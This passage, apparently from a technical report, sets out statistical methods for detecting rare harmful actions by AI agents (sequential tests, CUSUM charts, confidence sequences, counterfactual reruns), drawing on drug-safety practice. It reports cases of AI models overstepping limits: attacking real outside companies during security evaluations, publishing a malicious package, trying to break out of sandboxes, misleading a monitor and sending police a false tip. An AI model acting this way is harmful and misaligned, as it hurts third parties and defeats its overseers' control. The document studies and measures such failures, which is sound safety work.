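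Cutroneo and colleagues object strongly to treating these ratios as risks. They describe a growing literature in which researchers use report databases to claim that a drug causes a reaction, estimate how common the reaction is, or rank drugs by safety. This practice is known as "pharmacovigilance syndrome". The European Medicines Agency notes in its guideline that the ratios correlate with relative risks from epidemiological studies, but Cutroneo and colleagues call the correlation weak and point out that the evidence covers known associations.

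Part of this objection doesn't apply to a test campaign, because the tester knows how many runs had each condition. The sixfold ratio for compaction is therefore the ratio of the two observed risks. It still doesn't isolate the effect of compaction, and it depends on the monitor detecting violations equally well in both groups.

All of these performance figures come from drug safety. The agent evaluations discussed so far don't use disproportionality statistics, so the accuracy of these statistics on agent runs is unknown. The simplest test would be to plant a known link between a condition and a violation, then check whether the screen detects it.

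### Public databases of AI incidents

People who study AI failures from the outside have much less information than testers do. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that a rise in recorded incidents could mean that a technology has become more dangerous, more people are using it, or journalists are paying more attention.

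Abraham and colleagues checked the database against collision reports for self-driving cars, one of the few AI technologies with a proper denominator for calculating incident rates. Companies testing these cars in California must report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12. When each series was used to classify every month into a phase, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", the two classifications agreed for 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.06).

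Some of the mismatch is unsurprising, because collision reports don't require a notable event as news stories do. Since the two sources measure different things, one can't replace the other.

Mileage also affects how incident counts should be interpreted. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues interpret this as suggesting that the incidents are due to more driving rather than worse driving. But the *p*-value for the decline was 0.27, so the data are also compatible with no change in the rate.

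Nobody counts how often people make deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), so Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of "stars" that users had given eight deepfake programs on GitHub, giving stars less weight as they aged. After adjusting for this and for public attention, they found that the risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts did. But a star shows interest in a program, not use of it, so stars are a much weaker denominator than miles driven.

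Drug regulators use disproportionality analysis because it doesn't need a denominator, and in principle it could work on AI incidents too. An analyst would compare the share of one product's incidents that involve, for example, deleted data with the share for all other products. The incident database may be large enough, since Cutroneo and colleagues mention the method's use on databases with as few as 500 reports.

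Inconsistent classification is a bigger obstacle. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that some definitions of an incident include near misses and others include only harm that has happened. There is also no agreement on whether a recurring failure should count once or every time. If one product's developer reports near misses and another's doesn't, the mix of reported incidents will differ even when the products behave identically. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, none covers the whole database, although Abraham and colleagues used an automated classification of every incident.

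The mix of reported failures also depends on who notices them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Because people report only what they notice, public reports will tend to overstate the share of failures that are easy to see.

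## Tracking rates as new runs arrive

A developer whose agent is already in use gets new runs every day and wants to know quickly if violations become more common. Repeating an ordinary statistical test whenever new data arrive is simple but raises too many false alarms.

Suppose an agent's true rate of milder violations is one in 10,000, which the developer accepts, and runs arrive in batches of 2,000. After each batch, the tester counts all the violations so far and raises an alarm if a total at least that high would have less than a 5% chance at the accepted rate. Over ten batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8%, compared with 1.7% for a single test after all 20,000 runs. Both figures are low because violations are counted in whole numbers, so each check is stricter than 5%. For common behaviour, ten checks at the 5% level give a 19% chance of a false alarm, and twenty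 give 25%.

Each check adds another chance that the total will exceed the limit by luck, and a tester who stops the first time this happens never sees later runs bring it back down. If the checks never end, a false alarm is practically certain. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same point about confidence intervals, which are valid only at a sample size chosen in advance.

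### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a check after every observation, the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT). The tester names an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, here 1 and 5 events per 10,000 runs, and keeps a running score:

score = ln(probability of the data at the higher rate / probability at the lower rate)

An event is five times as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln 5, or about 1.61. Each run also subtracts about 0.0004, because clean runs are slightly more likely at the lower rate. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the higher rate, the limits are

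alarm at ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, and accept the lower rate at ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25

One event is never enough for an alarm. Two events add 3.22, which triggers the alarm if the second arrives by about run 820. Otherwise, a third event triggers it if it arrives by about run 4,800. With no events, the tester accepts the lower rate after about 5,600 runs, and each event postpones acceptance by about 4,000 runs.

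The true chance of a false alarm is closer to 3%, because an event usually pushes the score well past the limit. On average, the test takes about 8,700 runs if the lower rate is true and 7,200 if the higher rate is true. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same targets needs about 13,400.

*AgentAssay* (2026) applies the SPRT to agents' pass rates. It cites the classical proof that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average when the true pass rate is either of the two rates being compared. The paper deals with fairly common outcomes, in a setting where a test with a fixed number of trials would need about 109.

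Accepting the lower rate in an SPRT means only that it fits the data much better than the higher one. After 5,600 clean runs, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 5.3 in 10,000. The SPRT therefore suits decisions that depend on which of two specified rates fits better, such as whether to keep or withdraw an update, but it doesn't replace an upper bound.

### The version for vaccine safety

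The SPRT needs a specific higher rate, and a tester may have no idea whether a fault would double the rate or multiply it by 50. Kulldorff and colleagues (2011) solved this problem for drug and vaccine surveillance with the *maximised* SPRT, or MaxSPRT. It replaces the factor of 5 with whatever factor best fits the data so far. If *c* events have occurred and the accepted rate predicts μ, the score is

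*c* ln(*c*/μ) − (*c* − μ)

when *c* is larger than μ, and zero otherwise. Three events in 3,000 runs, where the accepted rate predicts 0.3, give a score of 4.2. For a test lasting up to 20,000 runs, an alarm limit of about 3.05 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%.

| Event | SPRT alarm if it arrives by run | MaxSPRT alarm if it arrives by run |
|---|---|---|
| First | Never | 180 |
| Second | 820 | 1,750 |
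| Third | 4,800 | 4,700 |
| Fourth | 8,900 | 8,500 |
| Fifth | 12,900 | 13,000 |

MaxSPRT reacts sooner to an early cluster of harmful actions, which might mean the rate is far above 5 in 10,000. But the tester can't accept the lower rate early and has to set the test's maximum length in advance.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health records, has used MaxSPRT to check new vaccines weekly. In February 2008, its researchers warned a US advisory committee about a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Preliminary data suggested that it doubled the risk of fever-related seizures compared with giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. Klein and colleagues (2010) then examined about twice as many vaccinated children and confirmed the doubling, which meant one extra seizure per 2,300 doses, or about 4 in 10,000. That excess is similar to the rates in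 these examples.

### Charts for a rate that changes later

If the tester lets the SPRT continue, a good record can mask a later rise in the rate of harmful actions. After 20,000 runs at the accepted rate, the score would average −4.8. If the rate then rose fivefold, the score would take about 11,800 more runs on average just to return to zero.

A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, uses the same additions and subtractions but never lets the score fall below zero, so earlier clean runs can't offset later harmful ones. With the alarm threshold at 2.89, the chart detects a fivefold rise in the rate after about 6,000 runs on average and gives a false alarm about once in 99,000 runs. Raising the threshold to 4.5 reduces false alarms to about one in 616,000 runs but increases the average detection time to about 10,000 runs. Over a million runs, we would expect about ten false alarms with a threshold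 of 2.89 and one or two with 4.5.

CUSUM suits an agent in continuous use better than a fixed-length test. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this kind of change detection for deployed models, with the same trade-off between false alarms and detection delay.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a detector that permanently ends an agent's deployment at the first alarm. It averages the evidence over an evenly spaced grid of possible higher rates, so nobody has to choose one, and its limit on false alarms holds as long as the true rate never exceeds the accepted one. The even spacing delays alarms for very rare events because rates below 1% get only about 1% of the weight. When the true rate is 5 in 10,000, making up for that takes roughly three extra events. A grid concentrated on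 low rates would detect them sooner.

### Planned checks and unlimited checks

*Alpha spending* suits a campaign with a few scheduled checks. The tester divides the total allowed chance of a false alarm among the checks, for example by allowing another 1% at each of five. With a check every 4,000 runs and an accepted rate of one event per 10,000 runs, the alarm would sound if the running total reached three events by the first check, four by the second, five by the third or fourth, or six by the last. Clinical trials have long used such plans, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI models, cites that literature.

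A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every run, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one so that an evaluator can check the estimate after each question and stop once it is precise enough. Confidence sequences suit a public dashboard, where people may look at any time and nobody knows when data collection will end.

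One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet against each possible event rate. Someone who starts with one coin and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever holding 20 coins. For each rate, the tester starts with one coin, places bets that would be fair if that rate were true, and rules the rate out if the total ever reaches 20 coins. Statisticians call this running total an *e-process*. If the bets favour rates around one in 10,000, the upper bound after *n* clean runs is about [3 + ln(1 + *n*/10,000)]/*n*. The table compares this bound with the ordinary bound for 20,000 runs.

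| Events in 20,000 runs | Ordinary 95% bound, per 10,000 | Bound valid at every check, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 18.0 |

A tester who will publish a bound only if every run so far has been clean can skip this correction. The rule of three gives a bound below the true rate *p* only if the agent gets through 3/*p* runs without an event, and the chance of that is 5% no matter how often the tester checks. The tester needs the correction if they are willing to continue after an event.

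A Bayesian result depends only on the prior and the data, not on why data collection stopped. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) bases its stopping rules on this principle, and some researchers argue that Bayesian analysis needs no correction for repeated checks. However, the principle doesn't limit how often a tester who checks repeatedly will raise a false alarm, and for rare events the result depends heavily on the prior.

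*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses similar bets for auditors who choose each test based on earlier results. This can establish that a failure exists, but the share of tests that fail is not the failure rate in ordinary use, because the auditor deliberately looks for failures.

*E-valuator* (2025), by Sadhuka and colleagues, applies sequential testing within a single run. A second model scores the agent's progress after each step. As *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains, the method divides the probability of seeing the scores so far in an unsuccessful run by the probability of seeing them in a successful one. It raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm in a successful run. At α = 5%, up to about 1,000 of the example campaign's 20,000 runs could trigger a false alarm. Reducing that limit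 to 20 would require a ratio of 1,000. The guarantee weakens in practice because the tester must estimate both sets of probabilities from earlier runs.

### When something else changes

A sequential test can show that the rate of recorded events has risen, but a change in the agent may not be the cause. In the example campaign, the life table predicted that milder violations would rise from 0.075% to 0.35% of runs if half the runs passed step 1,000. A customer who switched to longer jobs would therefore produce an almost fivefold rise, the kind the chart is designed to detect, even if the agent behaved the same at every step.

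The tester can fix this by giving each run its own expected risk, estimated from the life table separately for each type of task. The chart above subtracts four times the expected risk for every run, or 0.0004 for a run with a risk of 1 in 10,000. For a run with an expected risk of 50 in 10,000, it should subtract 0.02.

New model versions are harder to handle because customers may not know about them. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers change a model's weights and safety policies without changing the address that customers' software calls. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

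*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its model changes, discarding the old baseline and retesting the agent before it resumes work. This is sensible for high-risk uses, but a chart that takes an average of 6,000 runs to detect a fault will often miss one in a version that handles only 2,000. Running the same set of scenarios on every version compares the versions more directly. The old records are still useful for that comparison, even if the new version's chart starts from zero.

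New instructions can change the rate just as much. Slightly different wording about internet access changed the rate 30-fold in AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, so a major change to the prompt needs a new baseline too.

Improving the monitor can make the agent look worse. If the monitor's sensitivity rises from 50% to 75%, confirmed violations rise by half even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. The tester should run the old and new monitors on the same transcripts for a while, then run the new one on stored transcripts so that earlier and later rates are comparable.

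Repeated scenarios also cause false alarms. The SPRT treats runs as independent, but two runs of a scenario with the same trap could easily fail within 820 runs of each other. Counting only the first event from each scenario, or from each group of agents that share files, prevents one trap from triggering the alarm. The expected count then has to be the number of scenarios expected to be affected.

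### Why the newest runs look safest

Suppose a developer starts 1,000 jobs that will each last 2,000 steps, and checks them when all have reached step 250. The life table predicts 0.15 first violations by then and 6.4 by the end. Treating the unfinished jobs as complete clean runs would make the agent look about 40 times safer than it is. Leaving them out would also bias the estimate when job lengths vary, because the jobs that finish first are mostly short. As with any censored run, the tester should count each job's expected risk only up to the step it has reached, and add more as the job continues.

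Review adds another delay. The next table assumes that reviewers confirm 40% of detected violations by the end of the week in which the run started, 80% by the end of the next week and all of them a week later.

| Week in which the runs started | Runs | Violations confirmed so far | Apparent rate per 10,000 | Share expected by now | Equivalent fully reviewed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 4 | 8 | 100% | 5,000 |
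| 2 | 5,000 | 4 | 8 | 100% | 5,000 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 3 | 6 | 80% | 4,000 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 1 | 2 | 40% | 2,000 |

Dividing the 12 violations by 16,000 equivalent runs gives a rate of 7.5 in 10,000. A constant rate at that level would produce nearly the same counts, even though the apparent rate falls by three quarters. A CUSUM chart can use the same correction if each new run subtracts only 40% of the usual amount at first and the rest as review catches up.

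This correction depends on knowing how long incidents take to discover. Recent incidents make that delay look too short because only those discovered quickly are known so far. For example, an estimate made at the end of July 2026 from Anthropic's known incidents would have left out the one from January, which nobody found until August.

The monitor's raw flag count is a poor measure of rare events, although charting it would let the tester avoid waiting for reviewers. In the campaign, 200 of the 215 flags were false alarms. If the number of true violations caught doubled from 15 to 30, the total would rise only to 230, an increase that could easily occur by chance.

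### Delays caused by not looking

The delays in Anthropic's 2026 cases had little to do with unfinished runs or statistical uncertainty.

| Case | Date | Found | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 attacks an outside system | January | August | About 7 months |
| Earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

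The runs in the first two rows contained at most 34 hours of active work, so their transcripts were available long before anyone found the incidents. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem in July, and acknowledged that monitoring the evaluations in real time would have helped reveal its own problem sooner. The January case took longer to find because the first search missed its transcripts.

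The police tip came from an automated process in which the model invented tasks on randomly chosen websites and carried them out. On a site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, the model filled in a form as someone who might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. The site had marked it as spam. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic shut the process down when it found the tip and notified the police nine days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

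The tip predated the July review by five days, so the review could have found it much earlier. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the search began with cybersecurity tests, then widened to other runs with possible internet access, looking first for incidents as severe as the earlier ones and only later for milder cases. This order was reasonable, but it meant milder cases would surface late.

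Testers can't estimate a rate or a trend from Anthropic's October report on these cases, because it doesn't give the number of incidents or the number of transcripts searched. The review was also unfinished when the report came out. To study a trend, a tester should date each event by when it happened, because dating the first three incidents by their discovery would make them look like a sudden outbreak on 24 July.

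The remedy for these delays is to search every transcript soon after its run ends and record how long that takes. A better sequential test would not have shortened any of the delays. The July review found about one affected run in 23,500, and at that rate the SPRT described above has a 79% chance of accepting the lower rate before the first event occurs.

### Acting on one severe event

For severe events, a tester should not wait for the second event that the SPRT requires. Suppose the developer can tolerate at most one severe event per million runs. At that rate, a 20,000-run campaign has a 2% chance of producing any, so one confirmed event is already good evidence that the rate is too high. Waiting for another could mean a second person loses data. The first transcript may also reveal a cause, such as a mistaken network setting, that would affect many other runs.

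Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July because it had found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the incidents the next day. Anthropic has since added a monitor, and a single flag from it is enough to block the action, end the task and alert a person. In October, the company turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, although it considered the newly reported cases minor.

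A single flag should automatically stop only the flagged run, however. A person should then check it within hours and pause every run with the same tool or environment if the event is real. If every flag shut down all runs, 200 clean runs would have triggered a shutdown at the example campaign's false-positive rate, and staff would soon ignore the alarm. Before stopping a run, the system should save its files, running programs and working text, because investigators will need them to find the cause.

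## Confirming a signal by rerunning the agent

An investigator who has saved a run can restart the agent from an earlier step, change one thing, and see whether it still takes the harmful action. Doctors have long used a rougher version of this test on patients.

### Withdrawing a drug and giving it again

When a patient falls ill after taking a drug, assessors ask whether the symptoms went away once the patient stopped taking it (*dechallenge*) and came back when the patient took it again (*rechallenge*). The Naranjo scale turns the answers to ten such questions into points. LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs, publishes it in full. Five of the questions have close parallels in agent testing:

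| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction start after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |

A total of 9 or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and anything lower "doubtful".

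*Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* (Hammad, Afsar and colleagues, 2023) explains that rechallenge is stronger evidence than dechallenge because some conditions come and go on their own. Assessors still disagree about individual cases. In a study cited by LiverTox, two reviewers applied the Naranjo scale to 225 suspected liver injuries and agreed on only 45% of them (kappa 0.17).

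Rechallenge can also mislead if the patient knows what they are taking. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins (cholesterol drugs) because of side effects. Each received twelve one-month bottles in random order, four containing a statin, four a placebo and four nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, symptoms averaged 16.3 in statin months, 15.4 in placebo months and 8.0 in months without tablets. Without the placebo months, the statin would have appeared to cause the whole increase, about 90% of which also occurred with the placebo. Symptoms also faded as quickly after people stopped the placebo as after they stopped the statin.

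Doctors often can't try rechallenge. *Human leukocyte antigen pharmacogenetics in infectious diseases* warns that restarting the HIV drug abacavir after a suspected allergic reaction can kill the patient. *Correlation versus Causation?* examined 226 reports of liver problems in people taking the painkiller flupirtine and found that only 15 mentioned a rechallenge. In a simulated environment, a tester can repeat the experiment thousands of times from the same moment, which is impossible with a patient, and do so without hurting anyone.

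### Setting up the experiment

Most published explanations of agent failures come from a person or a language model reading finished transcripts. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading transcripts can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. They propose that anyone who blames an agent's history for a failure should restore the run at a chosen step, change only the history the agent sees, and let it continue.

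*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes the simplest form of the comparison. The tester takes the model's input at some step, *c*, edits it to make *c*′, and samples *N* next actions from each version. Sampling a single next action takes little compute, but a harmful action may take many steps to develop, so safety tests usually need longer continuations.

Context compaction is a good candidate for such a test, because the example campaign had too few violations to rule out a real effect. The tester could restore some compacted runs to the step just after a compaction and continue each one in three versions:

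- with the summary as the software wrote it
- with the summary plus an instruction that the compaction had dropped
- with the summary plus a neutral sentence of the same length

The first version is the unedited control. The neutral sentence serves as a placebo, because any added text might change what the agent does.

The branch point should come before the first harmful action, but late enough that a fair share of the continuations still contain a violation. If 10% of the unedited continuations from some step contain one, about 340 continuations of each version are enough to detect a halving of that rate. Detecting a halving of the campaign's overall rate takes about 50,000 full runs of each version.

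Restored copies of a run can agree with one another and still differ from the original, so at least one check has to be against the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random and a fixed script, rather than a model, chose the actions. They restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the random-number generator's position, and adding it made every copy match the original.

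The edits should be something the agent could plausibly have written or encountered. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into models' reasoning in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the model's immediate plan in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences sampled from the model itself at that point. If a handwritten edit changes nothing, the model may have ignored it. A model's stated reasons also need testing, because in the same experiments sentences about self-preservation had almost no influence on whether the model went on to blackmail.

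A single rerun with an edit proves little, even if the harmful action disappears, because it might also have disappeared without the edit. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) makes this point about its own examples. The tester also can't compare the original and edited runs step by step, because they diverge quickly. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web agent's chosen action from its options, and one step later the agent chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time. The tester should therefore run each version repeatedly and compare how often it ends in a violation within a fixed number of steps. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes an open-source tool that resamples a step and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes, but its developer has validated it only on artificial examples.

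Whoever grades the continuations shouldn't know which version they came from. If the grader has the same sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f* for both versions, then

observed difference = (*s* − *f*) × true difference

The grader's errors shrink the difference between versions but can't create one unless the edit itself influences the grader, as when Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled Anthropic's monitor. To guard against this, the tester can shuffle the versions together, remove the edited text, and give the grader the definition of the event and the actions taken after the branch point.

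### Why one transcript counts once

Suppose the tester restores the six compacted runs that had a violation and continues each one 100 times in each version. The table shows how many continuations had a violation.

| Original run | Unedited | Neutral sentence | Instruction restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 58 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |
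| Total | 66 of 600 | 64 of 600 | 10 of 600 |

Run A accounts for the entire fall from 66 to 10. If all the continuations were independent, a fall that large would occur by chance less than one time in a billion. Averaged over the six runs, though, the reduction is 9.3 percentage points with a standard error of 9.3. The tester has good evidence that losing the instruction caused the violation in run A, but almost none that compaction is dangerous in general.

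Another 1,000 continuations of run A would not help answer the general question because, as in splitting, they would all share one history. If the correlation between them were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as two independent runs. Anthropic gave the same reason for not drawing more answers from the same points in the Mythos 5 transcript. Each original transcript should therefore count as one cluster, and once the estimate for each is reasonably stable, the budget should go to more transcripts.

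The original violations don't belong in the totals, since the tester picked those runs for their bad outcomes. For the same reason, the unedited rate of 11% can't be taken as the rate across the campaign's 2,000 compacted runs. Estimating that rate would require branching from a random sample of those runs, including clean ones.

### Harmful actions left in the context

*Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient whose low mood returned after doctors raised the dose again. About a quarter of the earlier drug was still in the patient's system after the two-week break, so the rechallenge was only supporting evidence.

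An agent's earlier actions also stay in its context. If the tester branches after the agent has broken into one machine, a second break-in may happen because the agent is continuing what it was doing, regardless of the edit. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its own reruns. Rodríguez Salgado (2026) found in *History Anchors* that the strength of the effect differs greatly between models. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), even a correct decision about one item made a violation on a similar item more likely.

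Branching before the first harmful action avoids the problem. The tester could instead edit the harmful actions out of the history, but their effects may remain. If the agent has deleted an account, the account will still be missing, even though the edited history doesn't show the deletion. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that editing the history measures only the effect of what the agent sees. To measure the full effect of an earlier mistake, the tester has to branch before it happens.

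### Anthropic's reruns of its incidents

Anthropic applied these methods to three of its 2026 incidents. For continuations longer than one turn, another Claude model generated the tool results, so the environment only approximated the original.

The reminder to Mythos 5 that only the named machines were in scope lost much of its effect within a few of the model's own turns.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped | 95% interval, assuming 20 replays |
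|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 1 | 55% | 32% to 77% |
| 2 | 45% | 23% to 68% |
| 3 | 40% | 19% to 64% |
| No reminder | 0% | 0% to 17% |

The intervals assume 20 independent replays per row, the smallest number that fits all the percentages. On that assumption, the drop from 90% to 40% is too large to be luck, but the differences between one, two and three turns could easily be luck. All the replays come from one transcript, so the intervals don't measure how much results would vary across other runs, but Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

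Edits can also separate explanations that seem equally plausible from the transcript alone. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it recognised as real. When Anthropic reran the key moment without edits, the model acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business was long established left the rate at about 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions were read-only. An operator's note forbidding access reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether it appeared to have permission, and further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference.

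Mythos 5 responded differently. In continuations that began just before it committed to publishing the malicious package, stronger signs that it was on the real internet raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Even with those signs, it acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and it still looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of those continuations.

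In July, Anthropic cited the internal research model's decision to stop attacking a real company as one of its reasons for "cautious optimism". When Anthropic later reran the model from that moment for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of continuations. (With 200 reruns, for example, the 95% interval would be about 3% to 10%.) Reading the original transcript could not have revealed that stopping was an unusual outcome.

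A model with a low chance of stopping at one moment might still have stopped the attack later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions and a 90% chance within about 410. But if the same context kept leading it to the same decision, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

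In further edits, replacing the real company's name with a fictional one reduced the stopping rate to zero. Starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real raised the rate to 100%. A neutral opening raised it from 5.5% to 14%, so inserting text may itself have had some effect, and the 100% should be compared with the 14%.

Reruns also allow a fairer comparison between models. A July post on the forum LessWrong, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, objected that Anthropic was comparing models that had faced three different environments, and suggested starting them all from the same transcript. Anthropic did this in September. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 itself declined to proceed about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. At a decision point in the research model's transcript,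 however, Opus 5 almost never declined. A ranking based on either transcript alone would have been misleading. Each newer model was also continuing work that another model had begun and that it might never have started itself.

### Recreating the situation from the start

Anthropic ran simulated security exercises to test whether models would take harmful actions on their own. Each exercise could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and an automated auditor adapted it to what the model did. Severely harmful actions included planting a malicious package and breaking into an outside party's system.

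| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | 95% interval for 150 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 75% to 88% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 24% to 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 26% to 41% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is 49 percentage points, plus or minus about 10 points, so the improvement is clear. The data don't show a clear difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If many of the runs shared a similar set-up, all the intervals should be wider.

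Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates. Its auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour, so a fixed environment would probably have produced less. The models could also tell, at least partly, that the exercise was a simulation. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it believed the infrastructure was real but the people or companies were not. The newer models did severe harm only when they said the environment was simulated, and they reached that conclusion less often. A more convincing simulation might therefore give lower rates, but the original incidents show that a model can also mistake the real internet for a simulation.

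The results also depend on the situation. In a second set of exercises, which a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The two newer models clearly differed here, although they had looked alike in the first set.

A third exercise copied parts of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. This *positive control* shows that the exercise was not too hard or too obviously fake to produce an attack, at least from a model strongly inclined to attack.

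### Average rates and hidden triggers

An event can be very rare on average and still be likely whenever a particular condition, or *trigger*, is present. If a share π of runs contains the trigger, and the event happens with probability *r* in those runs and never in others, the average rate is

*p* = π*r*

The reaction to the drug abacavir is an example, because its average rate greatly understated the risk for carriers of one gene variant and overstated it for everyone else. *Pharmacogenomics of antibacterial and antiviral therapies* describes a trial of 1,956 patients in which 2.7% of those who received the drug without genetic screening had a confirmed reaction. No one had a confirmed reaction in the group that doctors had screened to exclude carriers. *HLA-B\*57:01 allele prevalence in HIV-infected North American subjects* reports that 47.9% of the carriers in that trial reacted.

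Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were affected. If the trigger behind them caused harm 82% of the time, the rate in the Mythos 5 replication, only about seven runs would have contained it. This figure is illustrative, because the six runs involved three models and the replication defined harm differently. A direct estimate would require the number of runs in the same scenarios that met the same conditions but stayed harmless, which Anthropic's accounts don't include.

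The average is a poor forecast for a deployment where the trigger is rarer or more common. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in real use, and the expected number of events depends heavily on that.

| Share of deployed runs with the trigger | Events per million runs if *r* = 82% | Events per million runs if *r* = 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 3 |
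| 1 in 10,000 | 82 | 33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 820 | 330 |

A new model that lowers *r* from 82% to 33% prevents about 60% of the events. But if customers also start giving it two and a half times as many tasks that contain the trigger, the total number of events stays about the same.

A clean test has the same limitation. The example campaign's upper bound of 1.5 severe events per 10,000 runs could hold even if the agent causes harm every time it meets the trigger, as long as the trigger appears in no more than 1.5 of every 10,000 runs. A tester who has identified a trigger should therefore report π and *r* separately, each with its own interval, and state the mix of tasks used for any average.

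Testers can estimate *r* through branching and simulation, because they control whether the trigger is present. Estimating π requires records of real use. In those records, a trigger such as an impossible task is easier to find than the harm itself, because it also appears in runs where the agent behaved well. If a trigger is present in one run in 1,000, a random sample of 100,000 deployed runs would contain it about 100 times, enough to estimate π to within about 20%.
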